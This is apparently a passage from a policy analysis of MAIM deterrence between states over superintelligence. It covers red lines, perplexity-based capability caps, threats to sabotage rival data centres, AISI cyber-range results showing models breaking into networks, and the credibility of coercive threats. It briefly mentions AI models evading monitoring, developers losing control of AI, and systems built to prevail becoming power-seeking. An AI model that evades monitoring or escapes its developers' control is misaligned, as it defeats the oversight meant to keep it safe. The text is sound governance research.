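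Their reply largely disposes of the fourth condition, since a state that sabotages a data centre has not yet suffered a first strike. It doesn't dispose of the fifth, because a threat to disable a project has little force if the attempt would often fail. They are only partly right about attribution. A developer whose training runs keep failing for unknown reasons may well slow down. But coercion also requires assuring the target that the sabotage will end if it complies, and an anonymous saboteur can't do that. If American officials can't tell whether they are dealing with China, Russia or a careless engineer, they can't find out what would make the failures stop.

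Mazarr sees the difference between MAIM and Cold War deterrence as a reason to reject MAIM. In his view, peace held during the Cold War because neither side could strike first without facing retaliation, whereas MAIM makes first strikes the normal means of enforcement. The comparison with Iran is closer, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

### Where to draw the red line

AI progress is gradual, unlike a missile launch, and resembles Schelling's example of a child who wades out to sea little by little. Strategists call advancing in such small steps salami slicing. Wildeford and Delaney ask at which step China is supposed to act, since the United States could reach superintelligence without there ever being an obvious moment to intervene.

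Abecassis explains why the line is hard to draw even for someone inside the laboratory. AI abilities tend to improve together, so a company that sets out to build a better programmer will probably also get a better AI researcher. Developers can't reliably predict how good the next model will be at a given task, such as finding software flaws. And a finished model can become much more capable when engineers give it better tools or further training. A foreign intelligence service faces all these problems and must also work at a distance. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) similarly argues that MAIM as a whole depends on states observing one another's progress, which is harder than its inventors acknowledge.

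The original paper suggests that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis thinks this is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish violations it can't detect without those inspections. It could instead threaten a target that is easier to find, such as an ordinary AI project or an asset unrelated to AI, but he considers that unprecedented and expects states to resist it as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja think states could avoid the circularity by starting with the espionage they already carry out and adding verification later. This would work only if that espionage could detect violations well enough to make the first threat credible.

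Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Laws that use vague words such as "reasonable" still constrain people. In Delaney's example, Russia doesn't know exactly what would get one of its aircraft shot down near NATO territory, but it is still more cautious than it would be if there were no such risk.

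These examples show that a threat can be vague about how much is too much, but in each of them the act is easy to notice. A blackout is obvious within seconds, an aircraft shows up on radar, and a court applying the word "reasonable" can hear witnesses and look at documents. A government trying to judge a rival's AI project may not know whether anything has happened. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold can be too vague to be useful, and they give "AGI" as an example.

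According to the proposal, if all other communication fails, the first mild act of sabotage can itself serve as a warning that the rival has crossed a line. This is plausible if both sides recognise the attack as a message, but the rival could mistake a covert attack for a technical fault.

### Fully automated AI research as a trigger

Hendrycks and Khoja favour drawing the red line at what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI carries out AI research and development with full autonomy. They distinguish this from people doing research with AI's help, as they do now. They think disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state were designing the next generation by themselves.

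By 2026 the distinction was becoming hard to apply. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that developers increasingly use AI systems to build their successors, and proposes measuring how much of the company's research AI performs. That share can rise a little every month, so the distinction is open to the same salami-slicing it was supposed to prevent.

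A simple calculation shows how much research could speed up before it is fully automated. If AI does a share s of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes 1/(1 − s) times as fast. That is twice as fast at 50 percent automation, ten times at 90 percent, and a hundred times at 99 percent. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, on the possibility of doing a decade's research in a year or a month. Under these assumptions, a decade in a year would take 90 percent automation, and a decade in a month a little over 99 percent. Real research also has to wait for chips and experiments, so the actual gains would be smaller.

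The curve supports the trigger to some extent, because the last few percent of automation make an enormous difference. But a rival could have good reason to be alarmed at 90 percent, when people still did a tenth of the work. A company could also keep a few employees approving the AI's plans and truthfully deny that its research was fully automated.

The rival also needs time to react. Abecassis cites the view that a recursion could be over before anyone identified it and responded, and he considers this stage about the latest possible trigger. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, getting from recursion to superintelligence takes months to years. Even a few months could be tight, since spies must notice the change, analysts must convince their leaders that it matters, and the leaders must decide on an attack.

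A figure such as Anthropic's could in principle make the trigger more exact. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. But if measuring the share properly takes that kind of access, a foreign government working from satellite photographs and stolen documents would probably measure it wrongly. A company would also be less willing to publish the figure if a high one could lead to sabotage.

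### Would a numerical limit help?

OpenAI has proposed a numerical limit based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions of the next word fragment are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction.

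According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics once the loss had fallen to about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual in the field, perplexity fell from roughly 2.7 to 2.1.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published these measurements on 22 November 2026. He suggested that AI companies agree not to pass a first limit until their ability to monitor AI behaviour reaches a particular milestone. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea in the company's post *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. But Constantin (2026) points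 out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post gives no value for the first limit and does not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

The proposal is about restraint among companies, but governments looking for a red line might well adopt a number that the leading developers had already accepted. Such a limit would stop salami slicing at a definite point, and it might work better than a limit on compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter from the evaluation group METR who prefers perplexity because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A compute limit would miss these gains, which would show up in perplexity.

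Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the proposal and publishes Anthropic's loss curve, but finds three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. The most serious is that loss covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results.

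oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on Kaplan's post, lists figures that show the size of the gap. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss of about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a loss of about 0.876 and scores 137, while o3 has a loss of about 0.902 and scores 149. A limit at 0.89 would therefore have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two.

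Kaplan's second objection is that developers can shift the measured loss by changing how they train the model or format the test. The third is that a cap on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. The companies also measure loss on their own private code, so an outsider can compare how fast two companies are improving but cannot tell which is closer to a limit.

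A common test would remove that last problem, but it would still be easy to cheat. Keeping the test secret makes it hard to pass off a weak model as a strong one, but under a cap a company wants its model to look weak, and it could submit a worse version. The threat of sabotage would make this more tempting.

Kaplan prefers to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Together they would describe the danger better than loss does, but would give two hostile governments more to argue about. Any of these measures could probably serve as a red line only if inspectors were already inside the laboratories, and Abecassis thinks MAIM has not solved the problem of getting them there.

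### Earlier red lines

Abecassis prefers a red line that outsiders can see, such as advanced chip fabrication or the concentration of compute in large data centres. Deterrence would then aim to prevent advanced AI development altogether, instead of policing its final stages. His conditions for successful deterrence include that nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the red line, and that whoever makes the threat can monitor the line. These two conditions are hard to satisfy together for AI, because a measure that tracks the relevant capabilities fairly closely, such as perplexity, is invisible from outside. A huge data centre is visible from space but might be used for other work, such as weather forecasting.

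He accepts that the earlier line would delay some of the benefits of AI. It could also require compellence, a drawback that has grown since he wrote in April 2025 because the leading developers already have very large data centres and are building more. Unless the line lay well above the largest of these centres, a state enforcing it would have to make its rivals dismantle or shut down what they have.

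He also wants researchers to study how Chinese and American attitudes to risk differ, and to consider deterrence that combines threats with inducements, such as credible promises to share the benefits of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja are open to drawing the line earlier. They say that if recursion proves too close to superintelligence, inspections could help states commit to thresholds with wider safety margins. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether advanced AI development can safely go ahead at all while states build such a system.

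### Would sabotage do more than delay?

Hendrycks and Khoja consider today's AI projects very vulnerable to sabotage. The hardware costs billions of dollars and gives off so much heat that developers can't easily put it underground, security at most laboratories is lax, and the chip supply chain is fragile. Defending all this would take a long time and divert money from the AI race.

Abecassis agrees that a state could do damage but doubts that it could stop a determined rival, partly because developers can restart from a saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have affected. In the exercises he has seen, sabotage slowed both countries' projects but stopped neither. Rehman and colleagues go further, arguing, according to Mazarr's summary of their commentary, that neither country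 could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Developers could make their projects even harder to hit by hiding them or spreading them over many sites.

Rehman and colleagues also argue that the threat gives a rival little reason to stop, because a state loses its project whether it halts or is sabotaged. Suppose finishing is worth 100 to a government, the remaining work costs 5, and halting leaves it no worse off than before. If the government risks only the project, it gains on average by continuing whenever its chance of escaping sabotage is above 5 percent, so the saboteur must be at least 95 percent likely to succeed to deter it. If the saboteur would also do 50 worth of damage elsewhere, whether or not the project survived, a 45 percent chance of success is enough to deter the government.

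Abecassis describes a dilemma. A threat of denial alone is too weak when a project could bring world domination and an attack would only delay it. Adding a threat of punishment makes deterrence strong enough, but it also makes a wider war more likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not prevent superintelligence. A state that races anyway has to spend money on protection, which slows it down. It may also avoid the methods most likely to provoke sabotage, such as fully automated research. If it ignores every warning, other states learn what it intends. These effects are plausible, but they are much weaker than assured malfunction.

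Sabotage also becomes less effective over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that algorithms and chips will keep improving even if nobody can build a giant data centre, so developers will eventually be able to pass today's frontier without one. They conclude that deterrence could slow AI progress but is unlikely to halt it permanently. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models a related problem, in which a capability gets cheaper to reproduce once someone has demonstrated it, giving more and more actors a reason to acquire it. Two rivals that could watch each other in 2026 might later have to watch dozens of smaller projects.

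Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM will hold for some years, until states can move to a system they can verify, and they don't claim that it will be permanent. The two sides disagree less on this point than they seem to. A delay of a few years could be valuable if people used it to make AI safer or to negotiate.

### What each side has to believe

Deterrence works only if the target knows about it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that the main decision-makers must already believe in MAIM for it to work, and they worry, as nuclear planners did, that someone will not hear about it. Delaney notes that many influential people in China seem to doubt that today's approach to AI will lead to superintelligence. American leaders might dismiss a Chinese threat because China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little.

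Norms are also an obstacle. Wildeford and Delaney point out that training an AI model is currently a normal activity, while firing missiles at a data centre is far outside what most governments would tolerate. Rehman and colleagues call threats to sabotage AI development "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage is self-defence against a coercive bid for total dominance. They expect norms to shift as governments understand the danger, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. But MAD became believable after nuclear explosions that everybody knew about, and a comparable demonstration by a superintelligence might come too late for deterrence.

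Shared belief could also make matters worse. The RAND commentary predicts that each side would scrutinise the other's research with near-paranoia, producing "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". It adds that a country could prevent an attack if it reached superintelligence first, which gives it a reason to speed up as it gets close. Declared escalation ladders might reduce the misunderstandings, but they would do little about this incentive.

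Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that the balance could also fail if AI makes the leading projects very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, leaving missiles as the only option. They also suggest that states locked in such a contest might build AI systems designed to prevail over an enemy, which could make the systems more inclined to seek power and harder to control. But slower progress would leave more time for safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether deterrence would raise or lower the total risk, because an unrestrained race is dangerous in many of the same ways.

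### How likely is it, and would it be good?

Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims, with the United States in the lead and China as the threatener, and puts a probability on each:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 percent).
- If so, China takes action that delays American AI development by at least six months (about 60 percent).
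- If both hold, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent).

Multiplying the three estimates gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 percent. The estimates are one researcher's judgements, and the result is sensitive to them. It would be 51 percent if each estimate were 80 percent, and 12.5 percent if each were 50 percent.

The second claim is also a poor fit for deterrence, because it holds only if attacks delay American development, and a perfectly successful threat would make attacks unnecessary. Delaney allows for this possibility when he says that the United States might choose not to race if it expected China to attack and expected to give way itself. The 25 percent figure therefore leaves out at least some of the cases in which MAIM would work best. However, a six-month delay falls far short of the original paper's goal of lasting restraint.

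Delaney considers whether such restraint would be desirable by comparing three outcomes. MAIM could escalate into nuclear war. It could succeed and lead to a long joint slowdown, after which China and the United States would share influence over the future. Or China might do nothing while the United States raced ahead alone. People who think nobody can make superintelligence safe without a long pause have reason to accept some risk of war to get one. Someone who thinks the safety problem is manageable, or who fears Chinese influence more than American dominance, may prefer the race.

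These preferences lead to opposite policies. Supporters of MAIM would leave data centres exposed and make sure Beijing understood the dangers of an American race. Supporters of racing would harden the data centres, threaten severe retaliation, and try to convince Beijing that the United States would not use its lead to crush China. Delaney recommends research on verification to both groups, since either might one day want to enforce a pause.

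## Whether the threat would be believed, and how a target can deter the attacker

A government that receives a threat against its AI project has to guess what the attacker would do if the government refused to comply. That depends on whether the attacker can damage the project, how much it would gain by doing so, and whether it would accept the consequences. A small state may badly want a project stopped but be unable to reach it, and a nuclear power that could reach it may not want to risk a war.

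### The threatener's test

A simple calculation combines these considerations. Let s be the chance that an attack succeeds, G what the threatener gains if it does, and C the direct cost of attacking. Let e be the chance that the attack leads to severe escalation, such as a major war, and D the harm this would do to the threatener. The attack is worth carrying out only if

sG > C + eD.

Ability mostly affects s and C, interest determines G, and eD represents the consequences. Suppose s is 0.5, G is 100, C is 5 and D is 1,000, so sG is 50. If the chance of escalation is 3 percent, C + eD is 5 + 30 = 35, so the attack is worth carrying out and the target should take the threat seriously. If the chance is 10 percent, C + eD is 105 and the threat is a bluff. The break-even point is 4.5 percent.

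Nobody can estimate the risk of war between nuclear powers that precisely, so a threatener may not know whether it is bluffing, and the target knows even less. If the target thinks the threatener's estimate of e is equally likely to be anything from zero to 10 percent, it should put the chance of an attack at 45 percent.

At a 10 percent risk of escalation, even an attack certain to succeed would not be worthwhile, because 100 is still less than 105. If a target doubts the threat because the threatener fears escalation, better missiles or hacking tools therefore can't make it believable, but higher stakes can. If the threatener's leaders think their state's survival depends on stopping the project, and G is 250, the left side is 125 and they would attack even at a 10 percent risk.

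Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China's leaders would reason this way. They think the leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war, which even a cyberattack could start. Delaney adds that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that an attack on it may look more aggressive than the attacker intended. The attacker therefore has to estimate how its victim will interpret the attack, as well as how much damage it will do.

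Interest is also hard to demonstrate. A government that lets its companies sell advanced chips to a rival, as Washington has done, will struggle to show that it finds the rival's AI project intolerable.

The test compares attacking with doing nothing, but a worried government usually has other options, such as stealing the model. G should then measure only what an attack would gain over the best alternative. That gain may be much less than the value of stopping the project.

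### What would count as success

An attack succeeds if it delays the project long enough to matter. Since a developer can keep copies of its weights and restart from a saved version, the delay depends mostly on how soon the developer can find other chips.

Suppose a training run has three months to go when an attack destroys 60 percent of the developer's compute. If the remaining 40 percent can continue the run, and training speed is proportional to compute, the rest of the run takes 7.5 months, a delay of 4.5 months. The developer could shorten the delay by renting capacity or diverting chips that normally serve customers. Even the full delay would leave most of a two-year lead over a rival intact, though it would eliminate a three-month lead. An attacker might therefore be very likely to do damage and still have little to gain. This is the main reason MIRI's analysis gives for questioning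 the credibility of such threats.

An attacker may also be unsure of its own abilities. James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, notes that when two states can penetrate each other's military networks, neither can be confident that a complex operation will work. If something fails, a state may not know whether its enemy caused it. He thinks this could mildly favor peace if both sides were about equally exposed.

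Evidence about AI models' offensive cyber capability changed quickly in 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the models try to break into. In April, AISI reported the first model to get through its simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) later reported results on its hardest range so far, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title broke in on every run they completed, without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

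AISI and the security firm SpecterOps took five months to build the cyber range, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. But the conditions favoured the attacker, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

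Real systems are harder. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges in tests on actual software and hardware, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the most difficult class. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is nevertheless alarmed. Its response to the December results, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), says progress in frontier models is changing the risk calculation for every organisation.

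One of its senior officials, Dave Chismon, had argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. But Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, also reported that software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates and that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

These results make it easier to believe that a state could get into an AI developer's network. They are much weaker evidence that it could delay the developer's work for long, and a delay of only a week would be worth little to a rival. Leading developers can also defend themselves with their own best models. The two models that beat AISI's range are American, and China's are some months behind, so AI hacking probably strengthens American threats against Chinese projects more than Chinese threats against American ones at present.

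Public tests may also help states make believable cyber threats, which has long been difficult. A state that shows exactly how it would get into a network gives the owner a chance to block it, so it usually has to ask the target to take its abilities on trust. A published test of an AI model shows roughly what anyone with such a model could do, without revealing any particular plan.

### Schelling on making threats believable

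A threatener whose attack would fail the test can try to change the numbers. Schelling's best-known suggestion is commitment, which means making sure that you can't back down, or would suffer badly if you did. His example is the American garrison in West Berlin. It could not have stopped the Soviet army, but so many Americans would have died in an invasion that the United States could hardly have stayed out of the war.

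Leaders can also commit themselves by making a public promise that they would be ashamed to break. This adds a penalty, R, for failing to act, so they attack if sG + R is greater than C + eD. If the chance of escalation is 6 percent, C + eD is 65 and sG is still 50, so without a commitment the threat is a bluff. If R is 20, sG + R is 70 and the threat becomes believable. But if the target refuses anyway, the leaders will carry out an attack that does their country more harm than good.

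Commitment is especially dangerous when the red line is hard to observe, as AI Frontiers argued it would be for progress towards superintelligence. Suppose one in ten rival projects has crossed the line, and a spy agency detects 90 percent of those but also raises false alarms about 10 percent of the rest. Out of 100 projects, it will correctly report nine and wrongly report nine, so half of its alarms are false. A government that has staked its reputation on a prompt response may then bomb a project that was keeping to the rules, when it could otherwise have waited for more evidence. Developers who expect such mistakes also have less reason to comply.

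The most extreme way to commit to a response is to make it automatic. Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume as Fearon, mentions the "doomsday machine" imagined by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, which would retaliate without any human decision. Mueller observes that the idea is particularly relevant to AI. Automating the response removes the risk that leaders will back down, but it also removes their chance to catch a false alarm.

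Reputation is another source of credibility. Schelling argued that a country's commitments depend on one another, because a government that backs down in one place gives others reason to doubt it elsewhere. States may therefore fight for things that matter little in themselves. A record of keeping its word could help a state make credible threats over AI, but the states most likely to make them have mixed records. Mueller notes that American and Russian leaders have often failed to follow through on threats in the past decade, and that China's many "final warnings" have also hurt its credibility. Delaney thinks a state could overcome such doubts by carrying out increasingly serious attacks.

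Schelling also described threats that leave something to chance. Hardly anybody would believe a state's threat to start a nuclear war over a training run, since the state would be destroying itself. It can more plausibly threaten a limited attack that might escalate beyond its control. Schelling compared this to two climbers tied together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but either can frighten the other by moving closer to the edge.

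A cyberattack with a 3 percent chance of leading to war could work this way. The threatener is willing to run the risk, and the target may give in to avoid it. But if ten such attacks each carry an independent 3 percent risk, the chance that at least one leads to war is about 26 percent. The expected harm is then more than 260, far above the 100 that stopping the project is worth. A government that judges each attack separately could end up taking a total risk that it would have rejected at the outset. Malicious software that spreads beyond its target, or automated defences that retaliate within seconds, could also make the risk of each attack larger than anyone intended.

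The target can also use this kind of threat, as in Fearon's comparison of nuclear conflict to an auction.

### Protecting the project

A target can use the threatener's test to work out how to deter an attack. In the example with a 3 percent risk of escalation, the attacker expects to gain 50 and lose 35, so the target has to shift the balance against attacking by more than 15. Mueller divides the ways to do this into protecting the project, threatening retaliation, and making it more attractive for the attacker to leave the project alone.

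Protection mostly lowers s. Here the target would have to cut the chance of success from 50 percent to below 35. It might use air defences, concealment, stronger buildings and software, or spare capacity in several places, possibly in allied countries too. The great advantage of protection is that it doesn't depend on the attacker believing in the target's courage or honesty, because the defences are already in place. It works best for a large and varied industry without critical weak points. Mueller thinks the size and diversity of the American AI sector already make it hard to attack effectively, though private companies may resist giving up efficiency for more resilience.

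Partial protection may achieve little, because an attacker can choose whatever the defender has left exposed. Protection also deters some attacks better than others. A low chance of success discourages a missile launch against another great power, which is expensive and dangerous. But if an attack costs almost nothing and carries almost no risk, the attacker might as well try it even if it will probably fail. A hundred independent attempts, each with a 1 percent chance of success, have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. AISI's median of $168 per successful run is therefore worrying for defenders even if their own networks are much more secure than the simulated one. They have to make failed attempts risky for the attacker, for example by detecting and tracing them, or limit how much harm a successful attempt can do.

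Mueller's first approach also includes destroying the attacker's weapons before it can use them. Between the United States and China, this could start the war the target wanted to avoid.

### The AGI Rideout strategy

Frelinger and Mueller make the fullest case for resilience in their AGI Rideout strategy, which RAND published in April 2026. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it and deciding afterwards how to respond. A state whose forces can survive a first strike doesn't have to fire at the first warning, and its rivals have less reason to strike first. Frelinger and Mueller were inspired by the developments that stabilized the superpowers' nuclear rivalry in this way.

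They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that attacking it achieves less. They also want the country to develop ways to counter new military capabilities that AI may give its adversaries, since these could encourage aggression. They aim to avoid disaster however the path to AGI unfolds, and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards.

This strategy seems robust because it does not require anyone to predict when AGI will arrive, agree on a red line, or trust Beijing. It could also make the United States less likely to attack, because a government that expects to cope with a rival's breakthrough has less to gain by preventing it. But if the first state to build AGI gained a decisive strategic advantage, surviving data centres might not help its rivals much. Resilience also does not slow a project that is dangerous because its developers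 may lose control of it.

Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also treats resilience as central and compares it to the secure nuclear forces that guaranteed retaliation during the Cold War. The analogy is incomplete because a surviving data centre only allows the developer to carry on and cannot punish the attacker as a surviving missile can. Mazarr therefore also wants the United States to keep a wide range of means of retaliation, so that no attacker could expect to go unpunished.

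### Retaliation and covert attack

Retaliation is most credible as a response to large, open attacks. Crippling the American AI industry with missiles would take far more than a few low-casualty strikes, and the attacker would risk a response from the entire American armed forces. Even a small chance of nuclear retaliation would weigh heavily in its decision. Below some uncertain level of violence, however, nobody would expect a nuclear response, so the target needs a smaller punishment that it would be willing to carry out.

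Mueller thinks a threat to retaliate against the attacker's own AI projects would often be too weak, because a state that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its inferior project to destroy the leader's. The target would have to threaten something more valuable, and the attacker may then doubt that the target would dare to escalate so far. Sometimes, though, retaliating after an attack would clearly be in the target's own interest, and the threat would then be believable without an elaborate commitment.

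Mueller mentions that a target could make escalation look more likely by placing sites that might be attacked near civilians. This is the opposite of the MAIM proposal's advice to build data centres far from cities. Siting them near civilians might strengthen deterrence, but it would do so by putting the people who live nearby at risk.

Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative to MAIM that combines hardening and threats of massive retaliation with secrecy, so that rivals can't tell how advanced American projects are. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. The secrecy could easily backfire, since a rival that can't tell how advanced a project is may assume the worst.

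All of this assumes that the target knows whom to punish. Mueller considers it safe to assume that no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, because American sensors would detect the attack and very few countries could carry it out. Cyberattacks and quiet sabotage are harder to trace. Suppose that retaliation would do the attacker 60 units of harm. If it attacks openly and faces a 30 percent chance of retaliation, its expected harm is 18, which is enough to deter it. If it thinks that the victim is only 40 percent likely to identify it, the expected harm falls to about 7, which is not enough.

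Secrecy may also lower the risk of a wider war. If that risk falls from 3 percent to 0.5 percent, the attacker's expected losses before any retaliation drop from 35 to 10. But attacks small enough to hide usually achieve less. If success is worth only 30, a 50 percent chance of it is worth 15, which leaves the attacker an expected gain of 5. The defender could remove that gain by bringing the chance of success below a third. Modest protection may therefore deter covert attacks when threats of retaliation do not, as long as the attacker loses something with each attempt.

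Being better able to work out who was responsible for an attack (attribution) would also help. Mueller regards this as one of the few measures with no real drawback, since it strengthens deterrence without threatening anyone who isn't planning an attack. It would also help a government avoid punishing the wrong country. He warns anyone considering sabotage not to try secret attacks on a serious adversary unless they are ready for exposure and the conflict that might follow.

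### Reassurance

The third approach lowers G by making the rival less afraid of what will happen if the project goes ahead. In the example, G would have to fall from 100 to below 70. Possible measures include cooperation between American and Chinese companies and more openness about what the United States intends to do with advanced AI. Mueller suggests that even a multinational project without China might reassure Beijing somewhat, if Chinese leaders expected America's allies to be a moderating influence.

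Mazarr proposes that Washington and Beijing formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. He accepts that they trust each other too little for promises to be enough, but thinks a pledge would be a useful starting point. Delaney considers a more technical promise. The United States could write into the rules governing its AI systems that they must not help it overthrow foreign governments, and that they must block attempts to build a new AI without the same safeguard. He expects the United States to be reluctant to limit itself in this way. China would also need some way of checking that the rules were real and that the systems followed them.

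Reassurance is most promising where suspicion is mild. Mueller therefore expects the United States to have more success reassuring other countries than reassuring China, at least in the near term. He warns that reputations change slowly and that foreign governments believe actions over words, particularly when the actions confirm what they already suspect. Rewards work best when they continue only while the other side behaves well. A rival that receives a steady share of AI's benefits would lose that share by attacking, whereas one that has already received a single large payment has no future payments to lose.

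### The dilemma of protection

A government can combine these approaches, but Mueller points out that it can't maximise both protection and the vulnerability that might reassure a rival. MAIM, proposed by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), relies on that vulnerability to restrain bids for AI dominance. Defences that bring an attacker's chance of success below 35 percent would remove that restraint, and would protect a reckless project just as well as a harmless one threatened by a paranoid rival.

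Supporters of mutual vulnerability can reasonably say that a state that makes its projects invulnerable asks everyone else to trust it with superintelligence. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggested that states might agree to keep their compute concentrated even when technology no longer required it, and to disclose how much they had and what they used it for. They would give up some security in exchange for evidence that nobody was racing ahead.

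But a data centre that China could disable in an emergency may also be open to attack by Russia, by criminals, or by a Chinese government acting on a false alarm. Mueller adds that vulnerability reassures a rival only if the rival is confident it could do enough damage to matter. The American AI sector is so large and has so much duplication that making it vulnerable enough would be difficult, and private companies own most of it.

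Resilience suits people who mainly fear that exaggerated expectations of AI will lead to war, because it makes attacks less useful whether or not AI meets those expectations. It does less for people who expect a race to superintelligence to end in catastrophe.

A government that decides to protect its data centres can give rivals a reason to attack before the defences are complete. Hardening and dispersing the data centres takes years, and rivals can watch much of the construction. If they expect the finished defences to cut their chance of success from 50 to 30 percent, an attack that would gain them 15 now would lose them 5 later. The work is safest if it begins before anyone considers the project worth attacking.

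## When a threatened developer or state would comply

A target that believes a threat may still refuse to give in. Most scholars expect targets to refuse more often when told to stop something than when told not to start it, and Sechser (2011) collects their reasons in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*. Schelling thought threats demanding that a target stop were less believable because the threatener has to make the first move. Barry Posen argued that a state that gives in to such a threat invites further demands. Robert Art pointed to the humiliation of a visible retreat. Loss aversion may be a fourth reason, since people tend to fight harder to keep what they have than to gain something of equal value.

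Money already spent on a project also makes an AI developer less willing to cancel it, even if the company ignores sunk costs. Suppose a model will be worth 90 to its developer and costs 80 to train. Cancelling before training starts costs the developer 10 in lost profit. Halfway through, 40 of the cost remains, so cancelling means giving up 50. On the last day it means giving up nearly 90. A threat that would have kept the developer from starting the training run may therefore be far too weak to make it cancel once training is under way.

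### The compliance condition

Let B be the value to the target of continuing, and h the harm that an attack would do. Let p be the chance of an attack if the target refuses, and r the chance of an attack even if it complies. Refusing is worth B − ph on average, and complying is worth −rh. The target therefore does better by complying if

(p − r)h > B.

Suppose B is 10, h is 50 and p is 0.4. If r is 0.05, the left side is 0.35 × 50 = 17.5, which is more than B, so the target complies. If r is 0.25, the left side is 7.5, which is less than B, so the target refuses even though the threat is just as credible and severe. The break-even point is an r of 0.2. Cutting r by ten percentage points has the same effect as raising p by ten, so assurance matters as much as credibility.

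A threatener can also increase h, but this harm gives the target a reason to comply only to the extent that p exceeds r. If r is 0.25, the target complies only when h exceeds about 67. If r equals p, the target won't comply however large h is.

The assurance dilemma is that one action can raise both p, the target's estimate of the chance of attack if it refuses, and r, its estimate if it complies. Suppose a government moves missiles into range of the target's data centres, which raises p from 0.4 to 0.6. If the move also convinces the target that the government may attack even if it complies, r might jump from 0.05 to 0.45. The gap between p and r would then shrink from 0.35 to 0.15, and a target that would have complied could refuse.

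Whether a threat works also depends on when it is made. In the training example, a threat worth 17.5 works only until the developer has spent 7.5 of its budget of 80, or about 9 percent.

The condition leaves out at least two things that make compliance harder. First, the target may fear further demands. If giving in creates a 40 percent chance of losing another 20 to a second demand, the expected loss from complying rises by 8, from 10 to 18. That is just over 17.5, so the target refuses even with good assurances. Second, the target may be giving up something that protected it. If an attack after compliance would do 100 worth of harm rather than 50, the target complies only if r is below 10 percent instead of 20.

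### How often compellent threats have worked

Sechser catalogued 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one state explicitly demanded that another make a material change and threatened military force if it refused. He excluded wartime threats, threats against non-state groups, threats without an explicit demand, and demands to drop a policy that the target had not yet put into effect. His catalogue would therefore include a government's threat to use force unless another state shut down a training run, but not a threat meant to prevent the run from starting.

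Targets complied in full in 87 episodes, or 41 percent. Challengers that spent more on their armed forces than their targets did got full compliance less often (36 percent) than challengers that spent less (60 percent). Nuclear-armed states that threatened non-nuclear ones succeeded in only 6 of 33 episodes.

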